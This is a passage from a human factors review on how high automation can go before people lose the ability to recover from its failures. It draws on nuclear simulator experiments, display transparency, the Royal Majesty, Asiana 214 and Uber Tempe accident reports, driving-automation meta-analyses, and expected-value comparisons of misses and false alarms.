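The remaining objection is that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. Wickens and colleagues argued that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid itself, for example when it disappears or suggests a wrong step. An aid that still works might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so it would not be surprising if more automation did no harm.

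The crews might have seen it differently. The procedure system could not continue because, with the valve stuck, the relief system was not in the state the next step required. The software had no fault, but the automation had stopped and the operators had to sort out the problem.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), an article by the same two researchers, addresses this disagreement. It reviews three aviation safety events and argues that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people perform. It classifies automation-related trouble into three kinds, which the table illustrates with the conflict tool.

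| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | An isolated part of the automation breaks | A programming error makes the tool miss a conflict |
| Systemic failure | The automation does what its designers intended, but on bad data or in combination with other faulty functions | An aircraft reports the wrong altitude, and the tool proposes a turn on that basis |
| Interaction breakdown | The design does not fit what people can know or do | The tool has switched to a mode that ignores climbing aircraft, and nothing on the screen shows it |

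The stuck valve comes closest to a systemic failure. Wickens and colleagues were therefore right that the experiment did not test the usual laboratory kind of failure, but the result is still relevant to designers. An upper bound has to hold for every kind of failure that is likely enough to matter. If *b*(*f*) is the highest acceptable level for failure *f*, the upper bound for the system is the lowest *b*(*f*) among those failures. For example, if controllers can cope with a crash of the tool at level 6 but recognise a turn based on a wrong altitude only up to level 4, the upper bound is 4.

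The journal published fifteen commentaries on the article. Some offered different classifications, such as van Paassen's (2024) four classes. Randall Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argued that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, both when the automation fails and when it "performs as designed" but an unsafe event still follows. This is practical because a controller with a wrong turn on her screen first has to see that it is wrong, whatever caused it. But the interface designer still needs a list of possible causes to decide which data to show, since a display that repeats the false altitude will not expose the error.

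Nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to the three kinds of failure, and researchers have tested some of them very little. In a review of 164 driving studies, Kanaan and Donmez found only two that used systemic failures. Laboratory aids tend to fail at random, so participants can learn how often an aid fails but not when to expect a failure. A controller who uses a tool for years may learn that it is unreliable in thunderstorms, and watch it more closely then. Experiments with random failures may therefore make experienced users look more vulnerable than they are, at least to failures that follow a pattern.

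### Other tests with people who are not students

Jamieson and Skraaning's slides list six experiments with participants other than students, including the one with the stuck valve. More automation improved routine performance in two of them and worsened it in one, and none shows a loss of situation awareness. The list is weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than it looks, because much of it consists of zeros, which mean only that the differences were not significant. One experiment had six participants, and another had three in each condition. The slides also show a zero for routine performance in the valve experiment, which did not measure it.

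The list leaves out the evidence from professionals that best fits the effect. It includes Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment for its routine result, but not for the extra errors that pilots made when the command display was wrong. Training and experience did not prevent these errors with the more automated aid, at least under time pressure.

Two of the other nuclear experiments on the slides are less informative than they seem. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. However, judging by the statistics, there were only six participants. Most were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when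 parts of it failed. The researchers found 17 probable cases in which operators had lost track of the process, and concluded after expert review that the expected harm had not occurred. This suggests that professionals can supervise very high levels of automation, but the experiment did not test a lower level for comparison.

Newer nuclear experiments do not agree on the best level of automation. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator task. The best combined results came from a design that acted with the operator's consent and from one with high automation. Hall (2023) found some benefits for computerised procedures that displayed plant indicators but had no built-in controls, which points to a lower degree of automation. The two experiments used different tasks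 and classifications, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Neither experiment establishes how people would cope if the automation broke down.

Measures of workload can disagree even within one experiment. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* compares a system that acts with the operator's consent with one that acts unless the operator objects. With the second system, people responded faster on a side task, which suggests less workload, but their own ratings during the task and their heart rate variability suggested more. A designer who used only one of these measures could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion.

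### Displays that show what the automation is doing

An operator may recover slowly from a failure because she could not see what the automation was doing. Automation transparency is the principle that a display should make the automation's responsibilities, goals, activities and effects directly visible. Wickens presented the side view of air traffic, which reduced the effect of a conflict tool's first failure, as evidence for the benefits of transparency.

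Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reported three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. The first two concerned automation of individual plant components, including controllers that keep a pressure or temperature steady, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence. Crews performed better when the displays showed what these devices were doing. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays showing its activity, but the benefits did not recur.

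One possible explanation is that component automation hides more from the crew than procedure automation does. A controller that compensates for a leak can keep the pressure normal, so the crew sees nothing wrong until the controller reaches its limit. When automation carries out a procedure, operators who know the procedure can already predict much of what the automation will do. The experiments did not test this explanation, and their displays differed in other ways too. Still, a designer should not assume that a display that helped with one kind of automation will help with another.

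Where transparency works, it can raise the upper bound without any change in the automation. Suppose that at level 6 an air traffic controller takes 20 seconds longer to deal with a failure than she would if she had been working by hand all along. She spends 8 of those extra seconds noticing the failure, 9 understanding it, and 3 on actions she is out of practice at. If a more transparent display halves the first two, the delay falls to 11.5 seconds. If the longest acceptable delay is 12 seconds, the display brings level 6 within the upper bound.

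The display does not shorten the last 3 seconds of the delay. If most of the delay came from lost skill, the designer would need practice sessions instead. Reading the display also takes time, which can slow routine work, and a busy controller may ignore it. The display can only show what it has data for. If it uses the same faulty sensor as the automation, both will be wrong in the same way.

The benefit can also depend on what else the automation does. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), extra information improved performance only when people also received recommendations. Testing the display at a low level of automation, without recommendations, would have shown no benefit. Designers therefore need to test each combination of automation level and display that they are seriously considering.

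### Is level the right thing to limit?

If a display can change the upper limit on automation, the level of automation alone does not determine how well people recover. Some researchers conclude that designers should stop thinking in levels. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argue that design should start from how people and machines depend on each other when they work together. They ask whether each can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary.

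The ten-level scale can give the same rating to tools that differ in what they show the controller and let her change. For example, two conflict-resolution tools at level 5 both send a turn to the aircraft once the controller approves it. One offers only the turn and an approval key. The other also shows which conflict the turn is meant to solve, and lets the controller change the heading or ask for a climb instead. The second tool may well keep her better informed and make errors easier to correct.

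David Kaber, who led the telerobot experiment, criticised the approach in 2018. Jamieson and Skraaning write in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that he was concerned that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results, and that models based on how people process information might not describe operators in complex systems. By their account, he still wanted to keep and refine levels, which he considered handy and the best that researchers could offer designers until somebody produced a replacement.

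Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model which predicts poorly is not handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust it. They doubted that finer distinctions would help, since researchers would need enormous amounts of data to say how people perform under each. They also reported that several airlines had defined fixed levels of cockpit automation but dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently, and no single scale can rank all the combinations. They added that when a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone in the audience found the concept of levels useful, nobody did.

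Jamieson and Skraaning had a similar difficulty when they tried to classify realistic work themselves. For a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six simulator scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check this sorting by counting how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how much the operators did by hand. They could get almost any classification by changing the formula. This problem and the airlines' problem both arise because degree of automation is only a partial order, meaning that some systems can't be ranked against each other. A conflict tool has one level per stage, but a power plant has hundreds of automatic devices, each with its own level.

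These criticisms are convincing against using a level number to predict performance. They are weaker against the bounding method, which uses levels as a list of options to test. A designer who builds two versions of a tool and observes controllers using them does not need a general law about levels. Someone also still has to decide whether the computer may send the turn without approval, even if that is called a question of interdependence. But the criticisms do show that a bound applies to a complete design, including its displays and the training of its users, so "no higher than level 5" means little without a description of the level 5 tool that people tested.

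### Users without training

A bound is also specific to a group of users and a kind of work. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that generative AI falls outside the conditions in which researchers established findings such as the lumberjack effect. These systems automate all four stages at once, for any subject, and nearly a billion people use them without training. Pak and colleagues leave open whether the known effects persist, grow stronger or change with generative AI.

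Most participants in the earlier studies were students with a few hours of practice, so the claim that the evidence comes exclusively from trained operators in bounded domains is only loosely true. The students still knew what the task was and what a good result looked like. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar legal problem may know neither, and would then have little chance of noticing a wrong answer.

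The lower and upper limits on automation both depend on the job, so a general-purpose system, which has no single job, cannot have a single acceptable range. An employer could still set a range for a defined use, for instance by allowing the system to draft replies to customers but requiring a trained person to approve each one. The employer would have to test this arrangement with the people who will approve the replies, because results from pilots and plant operators may not apply to them.

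### How regulators use simulators

Some regulators have begun to collect this kind of evidence themselves, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which runs a programme of simulator experiments on human performance. After the first three experiments, participants at a 2018 workshop decided that the next step was to check the method and see whether the findings applied more widely. The programme therefore recruited formerly licensed operators to run a scenario on two simulators, a full-scale copy of an analogue control room and a digital simulator covering part of the work. Professional operators are scarce, so it is sensible to start with simple experiments and then repeat the important ones with experienced people. A company designing a control room could do the same.

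The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has considered a proposal to let one pilot fly the cruise phase of a long flight alone while the other rests. Research it published in 2025 concluded that there was not enough evidence that such flights would be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. The concerns included the lone pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated, the other being groggy after waking, and the loss of the second pilot's checks.

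A level of automation that is acceptable with two pilots in the cockpit may be too high with one, even if the autopilot is the same. If the autopilot fails while one pilot is resting, the other has nobody to share the work with until her colleague has woken up, reached the cockpit and understood the situation. Recovery therefore takes longer, but the time available for it does not change.

EASA's research also puts the burden of proof on those who want the change. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant loss of performance with more automation, and treated this as a reason to doubt that such losses occur in complex work. The same result would not satisfy a requirement to demonstrate equal safety. Proponents of the more automated procedure system would have to test enough crews to show that any loss was smaller than the largest the regulator could accept.

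## What field studies and accident analyses can establish

Crews in a simulator know that somebody is watching them and that something will probably go wrong. Evidence from real operation comes from accident investigations and field data, which are records of many people using automation in everyday work or driving.

An accident report can show that a particular path to failure exists and how it unfolded, but not how probable it is, because investigators rarely examine the occasions on which someone noticed the same fault in time. Field data can include those occasions, so they can give rates. But people in the field usually choose when to switch the automation on, so hours with and without it also differ in other ways.

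### Why accident reports give no rates

Let *A*(*l*) be the number of automation failures at level *l* that ended in an accident, and *R*(*l*) the number from which people recovered. The share of failures from which they recovered is

*R*(*l*) / (*A*(*l*) + *R*(*l*)).

Accident reports provide *A* but almost no information about *R*. The table gives invented figures for two conflict tools that controllers have used for some years.

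| | Level 4 tool | Level 6 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents after a failure | 4 | 4 |
| Failures from which controllers recovered | 396 | 46 |
| Share of failures with recovery | 99% | 92% |
| Hours of use | 1 million | 4 million |
| Accidents per million hours | 4 | 1 |

Controllers recover more reliably with the level 4 tool, but the level 6 tool causes fewer accidents per hour because it fails much less often. Someone with only the accident reports would know just the first row and might think the tools equally safe. A designer who required recovery from 95% of failures would set the upper bound below level 6. The designer needs the number of failures to apply that requirement and the number of hours to compare accident rates.

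Voluntary incident reports provide some of the data for the second row, but nobody knows what share of recoveries people report. People also cannot report a failure that they never noticed and that did no harm.

Accident reports are still useful for setting the upper bound, because an accident can reveal a kind of failure that no experimenter had thought to test and that the bound ought to cover.

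### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody died or was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

According to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a GPS receiver determined the ship's position from satellite signals, and an autopilot compared this position with the programmed track and steered the ship along it. Automation therefore covered all four stages, and the officers' job was to check that it was working.

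About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed and ignores wind and current. The only signs were a one-second beep and two small abbreviations on the receiver's screen, in the chart room behind the main console. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to recognise the change, so the map on the console kept showing the ship on its track while wind and sea pushed the ship west.

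The officers did not notice the fault for the rest of the voyage, almost a day and a half. They plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver. They also relied on an alarm that sounded if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's estimate by more than 200 metres. After the fault, both devices calculated the position from the same heading and speed, so their results matched and the alarm stayed silent. The ship also had a working receiver for Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, but nobody used it to check the GPS properly.

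The crew missed more chances to catch the error on the last evening. The chief officer saw a radar echo where the map led him to expect the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different one marking a wreck about 17 miles away. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He then took no action when lookouts reported red lights and later blue and white water ahead. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero instead of the usual 3 metres. At the usual setting, it might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

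The NTSB cited the 1993 experiments on complacency and suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS might have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source. In its words, they were "sailing the map display". But its report also contains another explanation for the missed abbreviations. The officers may have learned to ignore them because they had appeared during many brief, harmless losses of signal. In that case, practice with more such failures would not have helped. One accident is not enough to show which explanation is right, and the investigation did not count crews on other ships who lost their GPS signal and noticed within minutes.

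### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport, and three of the 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) traces the accident to the last few minutes of a visual approach. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot selected an autopilot mode that unexpectedly made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to keep a chosen speed, into its "hold" mode, in which it does not control speed.

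The pilot was now flying by hand and did not know that the automation was no longer controlling his speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change of mode, and they did not monitor the airspeed adequately. By the time they began to abandon the landing, the aircraft was too low and slow to climb away.

Nothing had broken, so the accident was an interaction breakdown in the classification that Jamieson and Skraaning proposed. The pilot lowered the level of automation without realising it, and the danger came from the difference between what the autothrottle was doing and what he expected it to do. The usual experiment on upper bounds doesn't cover this case, because its automation works at a fixed level and then fails. A designer who tested each mode separately could also find them all acceptable and still miss the problem, so tests should include unnoticed changes of mode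 among the failures they cover.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Boeing denied the 777's automation had contributed to the crash and pointed to the aircraft's safety record. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* notes that this was the 777's first fatal accident since it entered service in 1995. But a low accident rate is compatible with the NTSB's account of how this accident happened. Pilots may have rarely lost automatic speed control by mistake, or they may have lost it often and nearly always noticed in time. To tell which, Boeing would also have needed to count the times pilots lost it and recovered.

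### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, carried out all four stages of automation by itself. One Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Uber had previously put two people in each car.

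According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to prevent braking for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving.

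The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its operators. The company had cameras inside its cars but seldom reviewed the recordings. They could have supplied part of the missing denominator by showing how often operators looked away on trips that ended safely.

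### What the investigators recommended

The table sorts the main remedies by what they would change. The entry on emergency braking describes a change that Uber itself made after the crash.

| Accident | Lower level of automation | Displays, alarms and training | Monitoring of people | More automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | None | Continuous alarms, clear display of the GPS mode, formal training | Periodic reviews of officers' performance | Automatic comparison of independent position receivers |
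| Asiana 214 | More manual flying, to maintain skill | Better training and documents on autothrottle modes | None | Protection against low speed throughout the flight |
| Tempe | None | None | Government checks on how companies keep test operators attentive | Volvo's emergency braking active while the computer drives |

The NTSB (2014) came closest to recommending a lower level of automation when it asked Asiana, in a letter, to have its pilots fly manually more often, both in training and on ordinary flights. This limits how long pilots go without practice but leaves the autothrottle unchanged. In a separate letter, the NTSB (2014) asked the FAA to require Boeing to improve its training on the autothrottle's modes and the logic by which the system switches itself on.

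The investigators asked for more automation where it could have stopped the accident. The 777 already had a feature that restored speed control if the aircraft became too slow, but it did not work in hold mode. Business Insurance quotes an NTSB investigator's estimate that, if the feature had worked in that mode, it would probably have added thrust 20 seconds before the impact, which might have prevented the accident.

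The original levels of automation may still have been unacceptable. An investigator can argue that a louder alarm would have alerted these particular officers. Showing that a lower level of automation would be safer is much harder, because manual steering or manual speed control would cause accidents on other trips. The investigator would need the accident rates at both levels, which cannot be estimated from one accident.

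The remedies also need testing. An automatic comparison of GPS and Loran-C would probably have exposed the Royal Majesty's error, but the officers were already relying on an alarm that could not detect every error. They could come to depend on a better alarm too, and miss more problems if it failed without warning, as people did with the backup aid in the 2025 air traffic control experiment.

### How partial automation changes drivers' behaviour

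Cars supply far more field data than cruise ships or airliners. The engineering organisation SAE grades driving automation from 0 to 5, a different scale from the ten levels. At its level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises and stays ready to take over at any moment.

The earlier evidence suggested that automating both steering and speed greatly reduced drivers' workload. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) averaged drivers' ratings of their own workload from 32 studies, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The mean was 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control (which keeps a distance from the car ahead) and 22.7% when the car also steered. In 12 studies that gave drivers tasks on a display inside the car, drivers completed 12% more tasks with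 adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and 161% more when the car also steered.

Only 3 of the 37 studies behind these averages used real vehicles. The review's definition of its most automated category also covers systems that do not require constant supervision. Drivers who are allowed to stop watching the road have less work than those who must keep watching it, so the 22.7% figure is a poor guide to partial automation.

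*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis that covers only partial automation. It combines 41 studies with a total of 1,482 participants; 19 of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. The table shows differences from manual driving in standard deviations, and a positive value means the measure was higher with partial automation. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

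| Measure | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and other relevant areas | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Other activities, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Other activities, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Other activities, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The gaze result is the most secure. It did not differ significantly between simulators and roads, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias. It also agrees with the complacency experiments. Some developers have responded to drivers' inattention by skipping shared control.

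The average difference in workload between manual and automated driving was near zero, but results varied with the drivers' tasks and the measure used. When drivers had a second task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as more demanding by 0.58 standard deviations. Without a second task, the ratings did not differ significantly. This fits the idea that automation frees some capacity, which drivers notice only when they have something else to do. Reaction times to a simple signal pointed slightly towards more workload with automation, but they are hard to interpret because a bored driver who has stopped paying attention may also react slowly.

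Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around or pick up a phone to relieve the boredom of supervising, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, drivers can give similar workload ratings without being equally occupied with the road. The safer conclusion for a designer is that handing steering and speed to the car does not reliably make the driver's job easier. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers likewise had no less work when they only monitored.

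Simulator and on-road studies differ most in their findings on activities other than driving. The simulator estimate comes from only three samples with widely varying results. On the road, researchers often watched the drivers or restricted phone use, which would hide an increase. But drivers on real roads may also hold back because a crash could kill them. The 2014 review reports a similar contrast in one research team's studies of gaze. On a test track, drivers looked away 33% more with automatic steering than with adaptive cruise control alone, while in the team's simulator they turned their heads away two to three times as often.

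Drivers' experience with the automation also seems to matter. In two of the studies in the newer meta-analysis, only drivers already used to partial automation did more non-driving activities when it was on. In a third, which followed 10 drivers for four weeks, they handled their phones more when the automation was on, but only in the second part of the study. The studies are small, but they suggest that a test with new users will underestimate how inattentive drivers eventually become.

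In most of these studies, experimenters told drivers when to use the automation. According to Vasta and Biondi, only Joel Cooper and colleagues (2023) compared this with letting drivers choose. Their 30 drivers did fewer other things while driving when they could choose than when they were told to keep the automation on or off. Perhaps they used the automation only when it suited the traffic. Assigning the mode makes it easier to isolate the automation's effect, but may not represent how people use it.

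Field trials can also contradict each other. De Winter and colleagues describe two trials of adaptive cruise control. In a European trial, drivers were about three times as likely to do something besides driving when the system was on as when it was off. In an American trial, 66 drivers spent 19% of their time on other activities whether the system was on or off. The European figure came from 416 selected video events, so differences in sampling may explain part of the gap.

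None of these findings measures how well a driver recovers when the automation fails. The 2025 meta-analysis excluded studies that examined only takeovers. Its results justify concern about the upper limit on automation but cannot set that limit. A designer would need to know how many seconds the driver loses, and a difference of half a standard deviation in gaze cannot be converted into seconds.

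### Does partial automation change crash rates?

Comparing crashes per kilometre with the automation on and off can be badly misleading. In the invented case in the next table, automation raises the crash rate by 20% on every type of road, but drivers use it mainly on motorways.

| Road | Crashes per million km, manual | Crashes per million km, automated | Share of manual km | Share of automated km |
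|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% | 90% |
| City | 2.0 | 2.4 | 70% | 10% |
| All roads | 1.55 | 0.78 | 100% | 100% |

The automation seems to halve the overall crash rate because it does most of its driving where crashes are rare. Comparing crash rates separately for each type of road removes this error. But drivers also decide when to use the automation according to the weather, the traffic and how tired they are, and most records do not contain all of these. A driver may also switch the system off just before a crash, which would then count as a crash under manual driving.

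The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has dealt with that last problem by requiring manufacturers, since 2021, to report certain crashes if partial automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. But the reports do not include the total distance driven with the system on, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. Manufacturers whose cars transmit data automatically also learn of more crashes than others, so comparing manufacturers' totals is unfair.

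Insurers compare cars that have partial automation with similar cars that do not, whether or not the driver was using it at the time. In 2024 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Simpler features such as automatic emergency braking had a much better record.

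This comparison avoids the problem of when drivers switch the system on, but it dilutes any effect. Suppose that drivers use partial automation where a fifth of their crashes would otherwise occur, and that it prevents a quarter of those crashes. Total crashes then fall by only 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a study would need about 6,000 crashes in each group of cars, even if the groups were otherwise identical. They seldom are, because people who pay for the system may drive differently and their cars often have other safety features. The insurance results therefore do not support the claim that partial automation makes driving safer, but they do not rule out a modest benefit or harm.

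Even a precise crash rate would not by itself give an upper bound, because the rate combines how often the automation fails with how often drivers recover, as in the example of the two conflict tools. A car company could lower its crash rate by improving the sensors even as drivers became worse at taking over.

### What a field study would have to record

To set a bound from field data, an organisation would need a log that includes uneventful use as well as accidents. For each level of automation, it should contain:

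- the mode at every moment, and whether the person or the system changed it
- every failure, including harmless ones, with the time it began and the time of the person's first correct response
- how long the situation allowed for that response
- where the person was looking and what else she was doing
- the hours or distance covered, with the traffic, weather and type of road

Some of this information already exists and goes unused. The NTSB could tell when the Royal Majesty's fault began because the ship's automatic log had recorded it. From soon after departure until Boston, the log showed a speed of 12.7 knots and a course that alternated between two wrong values. A shipping company that searched such logs across its fleet could find every loss of GPS and measure how long each crew took to notice.

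The log would let a designer estimate how often people respond within the available time, and compare this with the required share *q*. If *q* is 99%, people would have to recover from 299 failures without a miss before the designer could be 95% confident of meeting it. If a car has one such failure every 10,000 kilometres, that would take about 3 million kilometres, or about 30 million for a *q* of 99.9%. These figures treat the failures as independent, so the designer should collect failures from many drivers.

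A complete log would still leave the problem of choice. To solve it, the manufacturer could make a higher level available on randomly selected days and compare all driving on those days with all driving on the others. If *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the shares of hazards that drivers respond to too late on days with and without the higher level, and *u* is the share of hazards they meet while using it, the effect of using it is

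(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) / *u*.

For example, if late responses rise from 2.0% to 2.6% and drivers have the higher level on for 30% of the hazards they meet, the higher level adds 2 percentage points (0.6 / 0.3) to the rate of late responses when it is on. The formula assumes that the higher level has no effect on their driving while it is off, and that hazards are equally common on both kinds of day. The estimate applies only to the conditions in which drivers choose to use the higher level.

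Researchers should not randomly assign the public to a level of automation that simulator tests have shown to be dangerous, so a field study can include only levels that have already passed those tests. The study may show that the upper bound is too high, but if it finds no problem at the highest level it includes, the designer would have to return to the simulator before trying a higher one.

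## How reliability and the cost of errors move the range

A designer who knows how often people recover from the automation's failures still has to consider the two main secondary criteria, reliability and the cost of errors. Reliability is the share of cases that the automation handles correctly, and the cost of errors is the harm done by uncorrected mistakes, from wasted fuel to a collision. In the method of 2000, both serve mainly to choose a level within the acceptable range, but they also affect where the range begins and ends. If controllers overlook half of a tool's mistakes, that may be tolerable when the tool makes one mistake in ten years, but not when it makes one every shift.

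Reliability also affects how much automation helps the person using it. A controller who has to check every suggestion from an unreliable tool gets little relief from it, so a reduction in workload measured with an error-free prototype may disappear in actual use.

### When high decision automation is justified

Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high levels of decision automation where risk, defined as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability, is low. They also accepted them where people have too little time to respond, as in the last seconds before a fighter jet hits the ground, and in systems where nobody ever has to take over from the machine. A passenger lift is one such system, because when its controls fail it stops, and the passengers call a technician instead of operating it themselves.

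Everywhere else, Parasuraman and colleagues require the designer to show that a high level of automation will not cause complacency or a loss of situation awareness or skill. This requirement matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is.

Urgency alone does not justify a high level of automation. A pilot who has no time to make a decision probably has no time to correct the machine's decision either, so nearly every wrong decision will do its full harm. In such cases, a high level is acceptable only if the machine does better than the alternative, which may be a late response or none at all.

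Under Parasuraman and colleagues' recommendations for air traffic control, designers could automate the acquisition and analysis of information to a high level if the result was highly reliable, but they should automate decisions to a high level only in low-risk situations. In all other situations, the computer should at most suggest one solution (level 4), the same limit the National Research Council panel had set. A conflict tool could therefore project every flight path and rank the conflicts by urgency without human approval, but if several aircraft were converging near a thunderstorm, it would only propose a turn.

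The stricter limit on automating decisions is justified because decisions depend on priorities as well as facts. A prediction that two aircraft will pass within five nautical miles of each other can be checked afterwards, but the choice between turning one of them and making it climb also depends on how one weighs delay, fuel and safety. A computer with perfect data can therefore recommend a turn that a competent controller would reject, and the measured reliability of a decision aid depends partly on whose priorities count as correct.

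The permission for information automation holds only if the automation is highly reliable. An information aid that people use to decide where to look can be as risky as a decision aid, as the highlighting aid was in the 2025 air traffic control experiment.

### A manual last step

For designers who want to go above level 4 even in risky situations, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended keeping the action at least partly manual. For example, the computer chooses the turn, but the controller must send it to the aircraft by speaking it over the radio or entering it herself. This gives her one more chance to notice a mistake before it has any effect. The ten-level scale doesn't include this arrangement, because from level 5 upward the computer carries out its own decisions.

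The value of having controllers speak each turn, rather than approve it with a single key, depends on how often the computer is wrong. Suppose that controllers let 30% of bad turns through when they press a key and 20% when they speak, and that speaking takes five seconds longer. If 5% of the turns are bad, speaking stops one more bad turn in every 200 turns and adds about 17 minutes of work for each one stopped. If only one turn in 1,000 is bad, it stops one more in every 10,000 and adds about 14 hours for each. Preventing a collision may still justify that time, but the designer has to fit it into the controllers' workload, which may not be possible in a busy sector.

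It is less certain that people use the extra chance. In the capsule experiment, students who carried out the repair steps themselves followed the wrong diagnosis at least as often as those whose aid carried out the steps. They could copy the steps from a list, and a controller can read a heading from the screen into a microphone just as mechanically. A step that requires her to use the traffic picture, such as choosing when the turn should begin, might help her catch more errors. A designer who relies on the manual step should measure how many bad turns it stops.

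### Weighing misses against false alarms

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a way to calculate whether a person or a machine should detect failures, using expected value. This is the average outcome, with each possible result weighted by its probability. The designer needs the rates of misses and false alarms for both the person and the machine, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability that a failure occurs.

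In symbols, let *h* be the share of cases that contain a real hazard, *m* the share of hazards that the detector misses, and *a* the share of harmless cases in which it raises a false alarm. The expected loss per case is

*h* × *m* × *C*(miss) + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *C*(false alarm),

where the cost of a miss includes the benefit that a correct detection would have brought. The designer calculates this for the person and for the machine and picks the smaller.

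In an invented case, one pair of aircraft in 100 is on course for a conflict. Controllers miss 10% of the conflicts and intervene needlessly in 1% of the harmless pairs. A computer misses only 2% of the conflicts but raises a false alarm for 5% of the harmless pairs. The computer is better if a missed conflict is more than about 50 times as harmful as a needless intervention. If only one pair in 1,000 is on course for a conflict and the error rates stay the same, a miss has to be more than about 500 times as harmful. The threshold rises because there are about ten times as many harmless pairs for each conflict, so the computer raises more false alarms for each extra conflict it detects.

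The second situation is the usual one in safety work. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that dangerous conditions are so rare that even very sensitive detectors often give mostly false warnings, and that operators then often respond slowly or not at all. About five out of six of the computer's warnings would be false with one conflict in 100 pairs, and 98% would be false with one in 1,000. A controller who learned to ignore these warnings would get no benefit from the computer's low miss rate.

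Sheridan and Parasuraman's method can easily compare a person with a machine, because each has its own error rates. Using it to choose a level of automation is harder, mainly because the two work together at most levels, and nobody can derive their joint error rates from the separate ones. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment in which an aid gave people its judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if hazards and harmless cases were equally common. People who used it still performed poorly because they relied on it too little. Their performance was close to that of the least efficient model used for comparison, and they used the aid's help less effectively than pairs of people used each other's. Sheridan and Parasuraman noted that designers can also use their method to compare modes of automation,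 but to do this, designers have to measure misses and false alarms with people using each mode.

### Are unreliable aids worse than none?

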